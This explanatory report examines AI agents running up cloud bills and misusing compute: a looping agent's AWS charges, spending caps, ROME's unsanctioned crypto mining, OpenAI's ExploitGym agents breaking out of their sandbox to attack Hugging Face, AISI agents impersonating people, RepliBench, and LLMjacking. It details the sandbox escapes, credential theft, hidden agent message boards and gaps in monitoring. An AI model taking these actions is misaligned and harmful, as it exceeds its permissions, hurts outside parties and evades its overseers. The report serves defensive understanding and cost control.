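The oversized plan was the agent's own mistake, but DN42's members may have made the bill somewhat worse. Lan Tian's account has headings such as "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", which suggest that some of them tried, for fun, to confuse the agent and add to its costs.

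After about 24 hours, the operator shut down the agent, writing that the cost was too high and that there were "much charges on card". About an hour later, an email to DN42's mailing list listed the bill as $6,531.30 and included a request for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. According to the operator, AWS later reduced the charge to $1,894.

At AWS's list price in Virginia of about $2.15 an hour each, five m8g.12xlarge servers cost about $258 a day, only 4% of the original bill. The operator attributed the charges to the repeated deployments, which had duplicated the servers, load balancers and functions.

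As a rough estimate, suppose the agent created new copies at regular intervals throughout the day and stopped none of them. Each copy would run for about half a day on average, and its five servers would cost about $129. It would take about 50 copies, or one every half hour, for the servers alone to cost $6,531. By the end of the day, 250 large servers would be running, probably far more than an ordinary account's quota allows. The load balancers, functions and data transfer therefore probably made up a good part of the bill.

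AWS charges about nine cents per gigabyte sent from its network to the internet, with discounts for large volumes. A scan at 20 gigabits per second sends 9,000 gigabytes an hour, which costs about $810 before discounts. At that rate, data transfer alone would have matched the whole bill in roughly nine hours, so the agent can't have scanned at full speed for long.

Almost everything known about the case comes from Lan Tian and the operator. Kelly found that the original request required a sign-in and that the email was missing from the list's public archive. Lan Tian gives the bill as $6,531.10 in one place. One DN42 member suspected a scam from the start, and the request for cryptocurrency donations is a reason for caution about the figures. The title's claim of bankruptcy seems to be a joke or an exaggeration. But the sequence of events is technically plausible, and an agent wouldn't need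 unusually poor judgment to cause it.

It is also unclear whether the operator had set any budget alerts, so the case doesn't show that AWS's alerts failed. Even if alerts had been set, they can lag by up to 24 hours and might not have arrived much before the card charges.

The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed" and promised to restart with a restricted key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. The restricted key was the better idea, because it would also protect the operator from the next agent's mistakes. DN42 banned the agent and ruled that only real people may take part.

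### Wasteful plans, loops and forgotten machines

The DN42 agent made two errors that call for different defences. One was a wasteful plan, which costs too much from the first request. A person who saw the list of five servers could have rejected it in a few seconds, and a rule against large machines would have blocked it automatically. The other was a loop, in which an agent repeats an action that might be harmless once. A loop that creates hundreds of small machines would get past a rule about machine size, but a quota can stop it.

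An agent stuck in a loop can also run up a bill without creating any machines. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Reed Albergotti (2026), technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex to revive an ambitious project before he left for two weeks in Europe. The agent reviewed the same data over and over on a computer at home while he had a poor connection and wasn't checking. OpenAI charged him for the model's use through automatic $5 top-ups, each too small to look alarming. There were sometimes more than 20 in a day, and he ended up paying nearly $500.

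A loop can also keep a single job running. Modal's agent didn't create an unusual number of machines, but it raised its own time limit after each failure, so the limit didn't protect the operator.

An agent may rent a GPU for a sensible reason, finish the job and never shut the machine down, perhaps because its program crashed or its session ended. A creation alert helps little, because it went out when the machine was still doing useful work. The quota caps the number of forgotten machines but lets them run for months.

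Cloud providers can detect idle machines, but they tend to wait a long time before stopping one. An optional control in AWS's new spending limits pauses a GPU machine only if it has been almost entirely inactive over the previous 14 days. At $2 an hour, a forgotten GPU costs $672 in that time, and a group of eight costs $5,376. AWS has reason to be careful, since a customer may be keeping an idle machine ready in case they need it suddenly. But an operator who knows the job should take two hours can set a much shorter limit.

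Large companies can miss all of these for longer than individuals, because the extra cost is a smaller part of their bill. Amazon spent $1.8 million, 860% over budget, on a project that used Anthropic's Claude to match author information with product listings. It took five months to notice, even though it owns AWS and presumably understands cloud bills. Jacobs, in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, takes the figures from internal discussions that the Financial Times reviewed. The money went on model use, and Amazon called such cases small and isolated.

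### Limits that act sooner

The earliest defence is to limit what the credential may request. On AWS, an organisation can restrict an account with a service control policy, which overrides the permissions of the account's own users. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant cited by InfoQ, recommends policies that forbid expensive families of machines. Such a policy would have blocked the DN42 agent's first request for a large server. It works less well for AI research, where the agent needs expensive machines, but an operator can still allow one type of GPU and forbid the rest.

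A low quota limits how many GPUs the agent can start. If the job needs four, a quota of four keeps the worst loss over a 72-hour weekend at $576, compared with $18,432 for a quota of 128. The agent must not be able to raise the quota itself. Giving each agent a separate account helps keep its limits from interfering with other work.

Quotas and permission rules don't depend on billing data, so they can take effect before an agent spends any money. But Kelly points out that neither tracks how much a particular run has already cost. An agent with a quota of four GPUs can spend $5,760 in a month without breaking a rule.

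Alerts on new resources can catch some of what the rules permit. InfoQ recommends alerts on requests to start machines and to create CloudFormation stacks, which are sets of resources built from a template. These requests appear in AWS's activity log within minutes, and in the DN42 case a second or third identical stack would have been a clear sign of trouble. If an agent legitimately starts and stops machines all night, most of these alerts would be false alarms. An alert on the total number of machines running, or on a type of machine the agent has never used, would be easier to act on.

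Automatic shutdown limits the hours a machine can run. In *Uh… Why is this month's AWS bill so high?*, the CD Foundation, which supports open-source software tools, describes a simple version. Each machine must carry a label with its permitted lifetime or an end date, and a separate program terminates machines that have passed it. This stops forgotten machines and also those kept busy by a loop, which an idle check would miss.

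The timer should run where an agent failure can't affect it. Classmethod's *Prevent Forgetting to Stop SageMaker Real-time Endpoints Launched from Vercel* explains that a timer in a browser may never go off if the user closes the tab, and that a timer on the application's server can disappear when the server restarts. It instead uses a small program inside AWS that checks every minute whether the model server has passed its deadline. SkyPilot's instructions tell the agent itself to shut down idle machines, which is good practice but depends on the agent still working properly.

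An expiring key offers limited protection. If the DN42 operator had waited for the key to expire, the agent could no longer have created more servers, but the existing ones would have kept running and the agent could not have shut them down.

Kelly favours a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and checks each request. It could require a person's approval for every new machine, or forbid new machines during a particular run. Waxell sells such a gateway, and Kelly is fairly open about its limits. A gateway can't check requests that an agent sends directly to the cloud with its own credential, so the operator has to take that credential away. Waxell's budget policy also counts model fees but not the cloud bill.

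### What the clouds offer as a hard cap

A hard cap stops the service when spending reaches a limit. Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that cloud providers should apply one to every account unless the customer deliberately removes it. Willison expects that most customers would prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more, although the usual objection is that a business would rather pay extra than have its website go down. Willison's view seems right for an account used only for an agent's experiments.

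AWS announced its own spending cap on September 16, 2026. The customer sets a monthly limit for a project, which must be at least $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. When the project reaches the limit, AWS pauses it and stops all its resources. If the customer does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the data. In October, Willison noted a warning in AWS's documentation that the company was releasing the feature to a limited number of customers.

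AWS also offers optional controls that act before the date the project is forecast to reach its limit. They can stop new resources from launching about seven days before that date, pause idle ones at about five days, and pause the most expensive at about four. These controls suit a bill that grows steadily. An agent that starts 128 GPUs at $2 an hour each would use up a $1,000 limit in less than four hours, so AWS could not have predicted it days ahead.

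Operators should also check what "pause" means for each service. AWS saves a copy of the disks attached to an expensive rented machine, then terminates the machine. For some customised AI models, it deletes the weights, so the customer has to train the model again.

The documentation for the AWS cap doesn't give a reaction time, although it describes the limit as a ceiling on the customer's pre-tax costs. Its rule for restarting a paused project mentions "usage that was not charged", which suggests that AWS absorbs at least some of the overshoot. If so, AWS loses money because of the billing lag and has a good reason to shorten it.

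Google's cap covers much less. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services: the Gemini API, Google's platform for AI models and agents, and two services that run a customer's code on demand. Ordinary rented machines are not on the list. An earlier version of the page stated that the cap does not stop ongoing charges for computing and storage. For services outside the list, customers get only the usual alerts, according to *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ* (2026) by the Japanese reseller G-gen.

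Google launched the spending cap in July as a public preview. Google Cloud says each cap applies to one service in one project. G-gen tested the feature that month, and the cap correctly blocked the service at the limit. At the time, the block stayed in place until the customer lifted it. According to Google's current documentation, the service resumes when the next budget period begins, so an agent stuck in a loop on the last day of the month could start spending again the next day.

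Some smaller GPU clouds use prepaid balances. Runpod and Vast.ai, for example, have long sold credit in advance. They deduct from it while a machine runs and stop the machine when the credit runs out, so an operator who puts in $50 has a clear idea of the possible loss. But this protection disappears if the operator turns on automatic top-ups, as Albergotti found with OpenAI.

| | What it limits | Does it stop rented machines? | What can weaken it |
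|---|---|---|---|
| AWS spend limit | One project, by the month | Yes | Limited release; the project owner can remove it |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One eligible service in one project, by the month | No | Service resumes in the next budget period |
| Prepaid credit at Runpod or Vast.ai | The account's balance | Yes | Automatic top-ups |

For a rented GPU, Google's cap would therefore not have stopped the loss. AWS's cap would have, but only if the agent couldn't remove it. A project owner can remove the AWS cap at any time, so the agent should not have the owner's permissions. The same caution applies to Runpod, because its published skill for agents covers billing as well as machines.

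New AWS customers get something similar to a prepaid balance, with $100 in credit and the chance to earn up to $100 more (InfoQ, 2025). One user advised companies to block the permission that upgrades such an account to a paid plan, because otherwise someone, or presumably an agent, could upgrade it and start incurring real charges.

Cloud providers can enforce spending limits more strictly when they know the price of a job in advance. AWS rents time on quantum computers through Braket. *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes a limit that Braket checks whenever a customer submits a task. If the task would exceed the remaining budget, Braket rejects it before creating it. A cloud provider could do something similar for GPUs by requiring a maximum running time and setting aside the full price of that time before starting the machine.

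In December 2026 AWS introduced Bedrock Gateway, which gives each user, group or application a dollar budget for AI models. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, said in a speech that the gateway enforces the budget before a request reaches the model (Goldstuck, *AWS re:Invent*). ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) adds that administrators can choose to block spending when a user reaches the limit. The gateway would not have helped the DN42 operator, whose money went on servers.

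Even a spending cap that takes effect within minutes can allow a large bill if requests are fast and expensive enough. In *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that project caps for the Gemini API have a delay of about ten minutes, and fears being charged thousands of dollars in that time. The same delay matters much less for rented GPUs, because 128 of them at $2 an hour cost about $43 in ten minutes.

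### Who owes the money

The account holder usually owes the full amount. AWS's customer agreement makes customers responsible for activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, except to the extent that AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. Other large cloud providers have broadly similar terms. An operator who gave an agent a valid key has an even weaker case for disputing the bill than someone whose key was stolen, because the operator intended the agent to have that access. The American rule that electronic agents can form contracts without a person's review also supports holding the operator liable.

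The operator probably still owes the bill, even though they never wanted five large servers. AWS delivered what the agent requested and had to cover the cost of running the machines, whether or not they did anything useful. Disputing the card charges may not help either, since a bank could reasonably treat them as authorised, and the operator would risk losing the AWS account and any data in it.

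Providers mostly refund such mistakes at their own discretion. AWS took 71% off the DN42 bill, but the remaining $1,894 was still about seven times the list price of five servers for a day. Albergotti got nothing back from OpenAI. He had Codex draft his messages to the company's support chatbot, and didn't reach a person until he contacted the press office. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but an operator should not plan on a refund.

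The operator has a much stronger claim if the provider made the error. When AWS told customers in July 2026 that they owed billions, they didn't need its goodwill, because they had never used the services. A hard cap could give customers a similar claim. If a provider promises that a project will cost no more than $200 a month and then lets an agent spend $2,000, the customer can ask it to honour the limit. A budget alert doesn't give the customer that claim, because the provider promised only to send a message.

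## When agents use computing power for something else

An agent can misuse computing power without increasing the cloud bill. Suppose an operator has rented 16 GPUs for a training run and the agent uses two of them for something else. The cloud provider charges the same as before, so the misuse doesn't trigger any quota or spending cap. At $2 an hour per GPU, the operator loses $96 of computing a day and may notice only that training is slow. Agents have also used computers and accounts that belong to strangers. In the cases that follow, no outsider is known to have manipulated the agent, and nobody asked it to do what it did.

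### ROME and the firewall alerts

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, an open-source model for programming and similar work. ROME was trained partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempted tasks inside a sandbox (an isolated environment where it could run commands), and a program scored each attempt. The training process then adjusted the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts.

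*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by performing huge numbers of calculations. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder, which was reasonable, since human attackers often mine on machines they have broken into.

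The violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs of those episodes recorded the model requesting the steps that led to the traffic. No task prompt included those steps, and the tasks didn't require them. In one case, the agent had connected an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address in a way that lets someone outside get in through the connection. The team also found that GPU capacity meant for training had been used to mine cryptocurrency.

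The researchers' account of the incident doesn't give the number of GPUs diverted, how long they mined, which currency they mined, or whether they earned anything. The team analysed its logs statistically, but this part of the report lists categories of unsafe behavior without counts. The loss could have been a few minutes of one GPU or many thousands of dollars. It is also unclear who was meant to receive the coins. Mining software normally needs an address for its earnings, so if the model had copied a script from the internet, it might have been mining for a stranger.

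The team says the behavior emerged as "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. For example, when an attempt to fix a bug succeeds, training may reward useless steps along with useful ones, so a model that happened to start a miner during the attempt could become slightly more likely to do it again. The team could have supported this explanation by showing that mining became more common as training went on, or that attempts with mining scored higher, but it reports neither.

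The behavior may also have been a rare accident that the reward did not encourage. ROME was trained on more than a million recorded attempts. If one attempt in 100,000 included mining by chance, a million attempts would include about ten cases, enough to set off a firewall repeatedly.

News reports in March 2026 tended to attribute a motive to ROME. *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* (Oramas, 2026) said that ROME had apparently determined that more computing and money would help it complete its tasks. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* described the mining as a way to achieve a high score. The team's account supports neither claim. Live Science also wrote that the agent escaped and then used its freedom to mine, although the team never connects the outside connection to the mining. It also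 reported that the behavior didn't appear in training, but the alerts came from training servers and matched training episodes.

The Axios headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* also overstates what the team reported. The team describes an unauthorised connection and unauthorised mining, but not a model that moved itself to another computer or tried to conceal the mining. According to Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026), alarms went off and ROME was stopped. In the team's account, the violations recurred over multiple runs before anyone traced them to the agent.

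### Other explanations for the mining

The team's text doesn't make clear whether ROME did the mining. A reader of *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the team discusses the incident in a section about preparing training data. Larger models, including Claude and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, produced many of the examples from which ROME learned, and one of those models may have been the miner. But the team also says that it matched the alerts to records of reinforcement learning, which suggests that the miner was a model in training.

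Another commenter quoted a follow-up post and attributed it to Alibaba, though no one has confirmed who owns the account. According to the post, a model investigating abnormal processor use on a server simulated a miner to create a suspicious process, and monitoring caught it immediately inside a strictly isolated sandbox. If so, the agent staged the problem it was supposed to look for, which is a silly mistake more than an attempt to gain resources. But this account is hard to reconcile with a technical report in which the team at first blamed an intruder and the behavior went beyond the intended sandbox. The post may describe only one of several episodes, or a different incident.

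Participants in the LessWrong discussion also considered an employee who mined on the side and an outsider who used prompt injection. Either could have gone unnoticed by the researchers reading the logs, but that isn't the most likely explanation. A contaminated software package seems at least as plausible. ROME's programming tasks drew on more than 20,000 public code repositories, and criminals sometimes hide miners in packages that programmers download. An agent that installed one would start mining without having chosen to, and the firewall's timestamps would still match its tool use. Researchers should be able to tell from the logs whether the agent chose to mine, but the team's account of the incident doesn't reproduce them.

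At least one of the team's agents probably ran mining software, and probably more than once. ROME is therefore good evidence that training can produce expensive behavior nobody requested. Because the reason for the mining is unknown, it is poor evidence that a model was trying to make money.

In response, the team wrote tasks with hidden security traps, produced examples of agents completing them safely, and trained further on those examples. Many of the traps were injected instructions, malicious files or hostile tools, so training on them teaches a model to resist outsiders. But the team reported that no outsider had prompted the mining, so it is unclear how much this training would help. The account of the incident gives no before-and-after comparison.

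An operator without a firewall like Alibaba's could compare the GPU time it paid for with the jobs in the agent's log, but this is imprecise. SkyPilot's overnight run had 16 GPUs for eight hours, or 128 GPU-hours, and its 910 five-minute experiments account for at most 76 of them. The remaining 52 or more presumably went on starting jobs, scoring models and waiting. Nothing suggests that SkyPilot's agent used them for anything else, but a miner could easily have run in that time. A list of the programs running on each machine would be better evidence, provided the agent can't edit it.

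### OpenAI's agents and other people's computers

OpenAI's agents went much further in July 2026, and investigators documented the events in far more detail. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

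The trouble started in May, when, according to OpenAI, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access. It tried to break out through an internal service that supplied software packages, and failed. A few days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note on that service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and wrote their own. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet, and around the same time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access.

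On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Heavy agent activity continued until the service went down late on July 4. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. It closed the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on July 7. A day later, agents had a new message board and had regained internet access.

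The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. They then looked for accounts and computers that could help with their tests. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold relevant material, and they found login credentials that some of its users had accidentally published. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used someone's account at an unnamed storage company to store stolen credentials, attack programs and results.

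Another of these resources was on Modal, the GPU cloud where an agent had spent a night compressing a language model. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised an account at a second tech firm*, Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, says that a customer had published an endpoint (an address to which programs send requests) that required no login and let anyone run code in the customer's sandboxes. OpenAI's agents used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face and to relay requests to other services. Both companies say that Modal's own platform remained secure. The customer presumably paid for the computing the agents used.

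The endpoint belonged to CyberGym, another test of AI hacking. Business Standard's *OpenAI's AI agents compromised a customer at second tech firm Modal* reports that the same researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, run both CyberGym and ExploitGym, so the agents had in effect broken into a computer belonging to the group behind the test they were taking. OpenAI puts the total at four accounts across four services, according to Financial Express' *After Hugging Face, OpenAI’s rogue AI agent hacks another tech firm*. A login requirement would have kept strangers out of the CyberGym endpoint, and it would do the same for any rented machine connected to the public internet.

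OpenAI says the agents' motive was to cheat by getting the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a different account. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 1,200 test agents had joined the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the test agents had worked out how to produce correct answers to any of their tasks, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that grew out of this effort. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents feared, so the agents could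 have cheated successfully without the attack.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

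On July 19, agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found keys that earlier agents had left behind. They used the keys to regain administrator control of the package service, then reached OpenAI's own cloud account, where they created load balancers that may have exposed internal systems to the internet. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An alert about the later agents' activity led OpenAI to discover its own agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

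### The AI Security Institute's tests

A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. Its agents had to find protected information in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs.

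In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and posed as several invented people to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent people files and messages intended to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code, which would have given it the use of their computers. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

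Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Such actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found, and most of the actions belonged to one continuous effort.

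Like OpenAI, AISI had made some tasks harder than it intended. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits. In other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed but went beyond the limits anyway. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told.

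The activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI now plans to monitor its tests as they run and restrict their internet access.

### From the tests to ordinary use

Neither OpenAI nor AISI tested a product as customers use it. A public model with its filters on would probably have refused to start many of these tasks. The agents also spent their runs looking for ways to break into things, so they may have seen a real website as another target. AISI cannot yet tell when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people and when they thought they were in an exercise. An agent that mistakes a real maintainer for a fictional one is still dangerous, but its behavior is weaker evidence of how it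 would act on an ordinary task, such as booking a hotel.

Some of the other conditions are ordinary, however. Anyone who gives an agent a browser and a cloud key has given it internet access and the means to start machines. Ordinary tasks also sometimes turn out to be impossible, because a link is dead or the agent lacks permission to open a file. Filters against cyber misuse look for hacking, so they may not flag a request to fill in a spreadsheet. Yet a spreadsheet task led an OpenAI agent to try to break out in May, and a search for medical spending figures led another into Australia's Medicare portal. Both agents were internal models without a public product's safeguards.

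After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often models working on ExploitGym compromise systems outside the task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they take effect, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt it examined.

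If this holds up, it is the best evidence that ordinary products are much safer than the tests suggest. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself and published only relative rates, so outsiders can't tell how low the final rate is. If 3% of attempts originally compromised an outside system, a hundredfold reduction would still leave a company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day with about three incidents a day. The starting rate for ordinary office work is presumably far lower, but there is no good estimate of it.

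AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is somewhat reassuring, given how many people now use agents, but it would be more reassuring if those people were checking for such activity. OpenAI has a security team and still connected its agents to the attack only after the victim had made the attack public. A small business that leaves an agent running overnight is unlikely to be monitoring its outbound traffic.

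### Why more computing power helps with almost any goal

Long before these incidents, some researchers predicted that AI systems would try to gain resources whatever their purpose. Steve Omohundro argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom later used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that very different goals can lead to the same intermediate steps. Semafor connected ROME's mining to this idea.

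Whatever its goal, an agent with more resources can always do at least as well as before, because it can leave the extra unused. Usually it can do better. If one attempt at a problem succeeds 10% of the time, ten independent attempts succeed at least once 65% of the time, whether the agent is trying to prove a theorem, find a cheap flight or break into a computer system. SkyPilot's agent benefited in the same way from having 16 GPUs instead of one.

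That makes resources useful, but an agent won't necessarily take them. Getting them takes time and may lead someone to shut the agent down, and a well-trained agent should also give weight to what its operator allows. The extra resources have to be worth enough to the agent to outweigh all these considerations. SkyPilot's agent could have tested more ideas with 32 GPUs, but it had plenty to do with the 16 it was allowed and appears to have stayed within that limit. By this argument, trouble is most likely when an agent is stuck and sees little risk in breaking the rules.

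OpenAI's agents fit this prediction well. Most of those on the message board had impossible tasks and so had nothing to gain by working within the rules. The agents gathered credentials, accounts and servers as steps towards a passing score, but they had little need for processing power itself. The Modal customer's sandbox was valuable mostly because it was outside the network limits that OpenAI had imposed. AISI's agents also gathered identities and accounts.

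ROME fits the argument badly, even though it is the case people most often connect with it. Mining uses processing power, and the coins are useful only to an agent that can spend them on its task. Nothing in *Let It Flow* suggests that ROME could spend anything or tried to. A training episode also ends when the attempt at the task does, so mining would have little time to help.

Another, simpler explanation for the OpenAI case is that the model may have learned to probe its environment for workarounds when it is stuck, without reasoning that resources are useful for any goal. During training, one agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator rights, changed the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over part of a training run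 that contributed to the research model.

If the behavior is a habit learned in training, developers can weaken it by repairing impossible tasks and no longer rewarding the shortcuts. If a model instead reasons that extra access would help, the behavior could return whenever the benefit looks large enough, even after the training tasks are fixed. Both causes can also occur together, and the evidence so far doesn't distinguish between them.

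The more worrying form of the argument is that agents will gather resources for general use, beyond what the current task needs. None of these incidents clearly shows that. The closest example is in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, where some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to produce information for the others. An agent pursuing only its own score had no obvious reason to do this. OpenAI thinks the improvised cooperation began as a spillover from training in which agents worked together through an approved tool.

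### Tests of whether models can get computing power or money

Researchers have also tested whether models could obtain resources if they tried. OpenAI's early test of Operator on a GPU rental site went only as far as the payment step. A broader test, also from 2025, is RepliBench, which AISI researchers built to find out whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's files, installing them on new machines, and staying in operation.

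The five models in the original study could start machines at cloud providers but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies of themselves that would keep running reliably. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine when only the hardest versions were used. The researchers concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of copying itself at the time.

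Those models are long out of date, so the results surely understate what current ones can do. But the scores are generous in another respect, because allowing ten attempts hides failures that might get a real agent caught, and success at separate steps doesn't mean that a model can complete them all in sequence. Such tests also don't measure whether a model would try to obtain the resources without being told to, since the researchers instruct it to do so.

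The incidents of July 2026 suggest that identity checks were a weaker barrier than they seemed in RepliBench. OpenAI's agents didn't have to prove who they were or pay for a server, because they used credentials that account holders had exposed and a sandbox that a customer had left open. A cloud company can check every new customer carefully and still serve an agent that has found an existing customer's key.

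Money seems to be harder for agents to get. Neither OpenAI's nor AISI's incident report describes an agent that earned money and rented computers with it. ROME's mining comes closest, but there is no record of any earnings. Mined coins are usually worth less than the rent on the GPUs, so mining makes financial sense mainly when somebody else is paying for the machines.

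## Stolen access and deliberate misuse

In the incidents of July 2026, agents used other people's accounts without being told to. Criminals do this deliberately and have made a business of it. Some steal access to AI models or cloud machines and leave the account holder with the bill. Others pay for their own access and use agents for fraud, fake accounts or break-ins.

### From an exposed key to a resold model

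LLMjacking is the use of stolen access to run AI models at the account holder's expense. The security company Sysdig first described it in 2024. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers and its incident-response business, Mandiant, reported that LLMjacking had become an organised trade. Mandiant had handled several cases that year at finance, retail, technology and transport companies. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and, in the worst cases, reached $1 million before the thieves lost access.

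The thieves need either a credential or an unprotected model. Programmers sometimes accidentally publish API keys with their code, and some companies put a model on the internet without requiring a login. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that the firm Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers around the start of 2026. The firm found that attackers tried an exposed model within hours of its appearing in search tools for internet-connected machines. In Mandiant's cases, attackers usually got in with a stolen cloud credential, which may give access to much more than a model.

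Next, the thieves find out what the credential lets them do. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's cloud AI services were off until the intruders turned them on. A company can therefore get a huge bill for an AI service it has never used.

Some thieves use the models themselves, but many sell the access. Google calls the sellers LLM Mixers. A mixer pools credentials stolen from many victims and sells subscriptions. It routes each subscriber request through one victim's account, and that victim pays. Google noticed that the mixers are often run by a different group from the one that stole the credentials.

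Earlier resellers tried to keep each victim's bill small enough to escape notice. One that Sysdig examined had 55 keys just for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*. Many customers just wanted a school essay written, or lived in a country where they couldn't use ChatGPT.

By 2026, some thieves were running up charges on victims' accounts as fast as they could. A mixer called Jet Night sold unlimited use for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. If those calls account for the whole amount, each cost about $2, which is high for one chatbot question but plausible for an agent that sends a long history back to the model at every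 step. The total may also include other calls. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims had found the theft and cancelled their keys.

Pillar Security found a marketplace selling access at 40% to 60% below the normal price, while LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, cites discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company closes the account.

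Thieves also steal GPU time. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes an intruder who entered a company's Google Cloud account with an exposed credential, applied for a higher GPU quota, and ran several large machines at the company's expense.

Spies can also use a victim's cloud to run AI models with less outside monitoring. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked espionage group of doing this in cloud accounts it had broken into. An AI company can watch for misuse of a model on its own servers, but it can't see what somebody does with a copy running elsewhere.

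### A $14,000 bill for one day

Small businesses are vulnerable too. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was then charged $14,000 for a single day.

The team had experimented with a chatbot on Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models. It planned to use Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, and expected to pay less than $100. Attackers copied the access keys from one of its rented machines and used them to run Claude models. The keys gave full access to Bedrock, and since 2025 AWS has made all Bedrock models available by default, so the attackers could also use models the agency had not planned to use.

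The team could have avoided most of this with little effort. A program on a rented AWS machine can use temporary credentials that expire within hours, so a stolen copy soon stops working. The team could also have restricted the program to Haiku, so that a thief could still have run up a bill, but more slowly. A budget alert would probably have come too late.

An alert on the calls themselves would have come sooner. A team that never uses its AI account at night, for example, could set an alert for any call made then. Mandiant advises companies to watch for anyone turning on AI services. If a company doesn't use AI in an account, one such event is enough reason to investigate.

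### Why model access pays faster than mining

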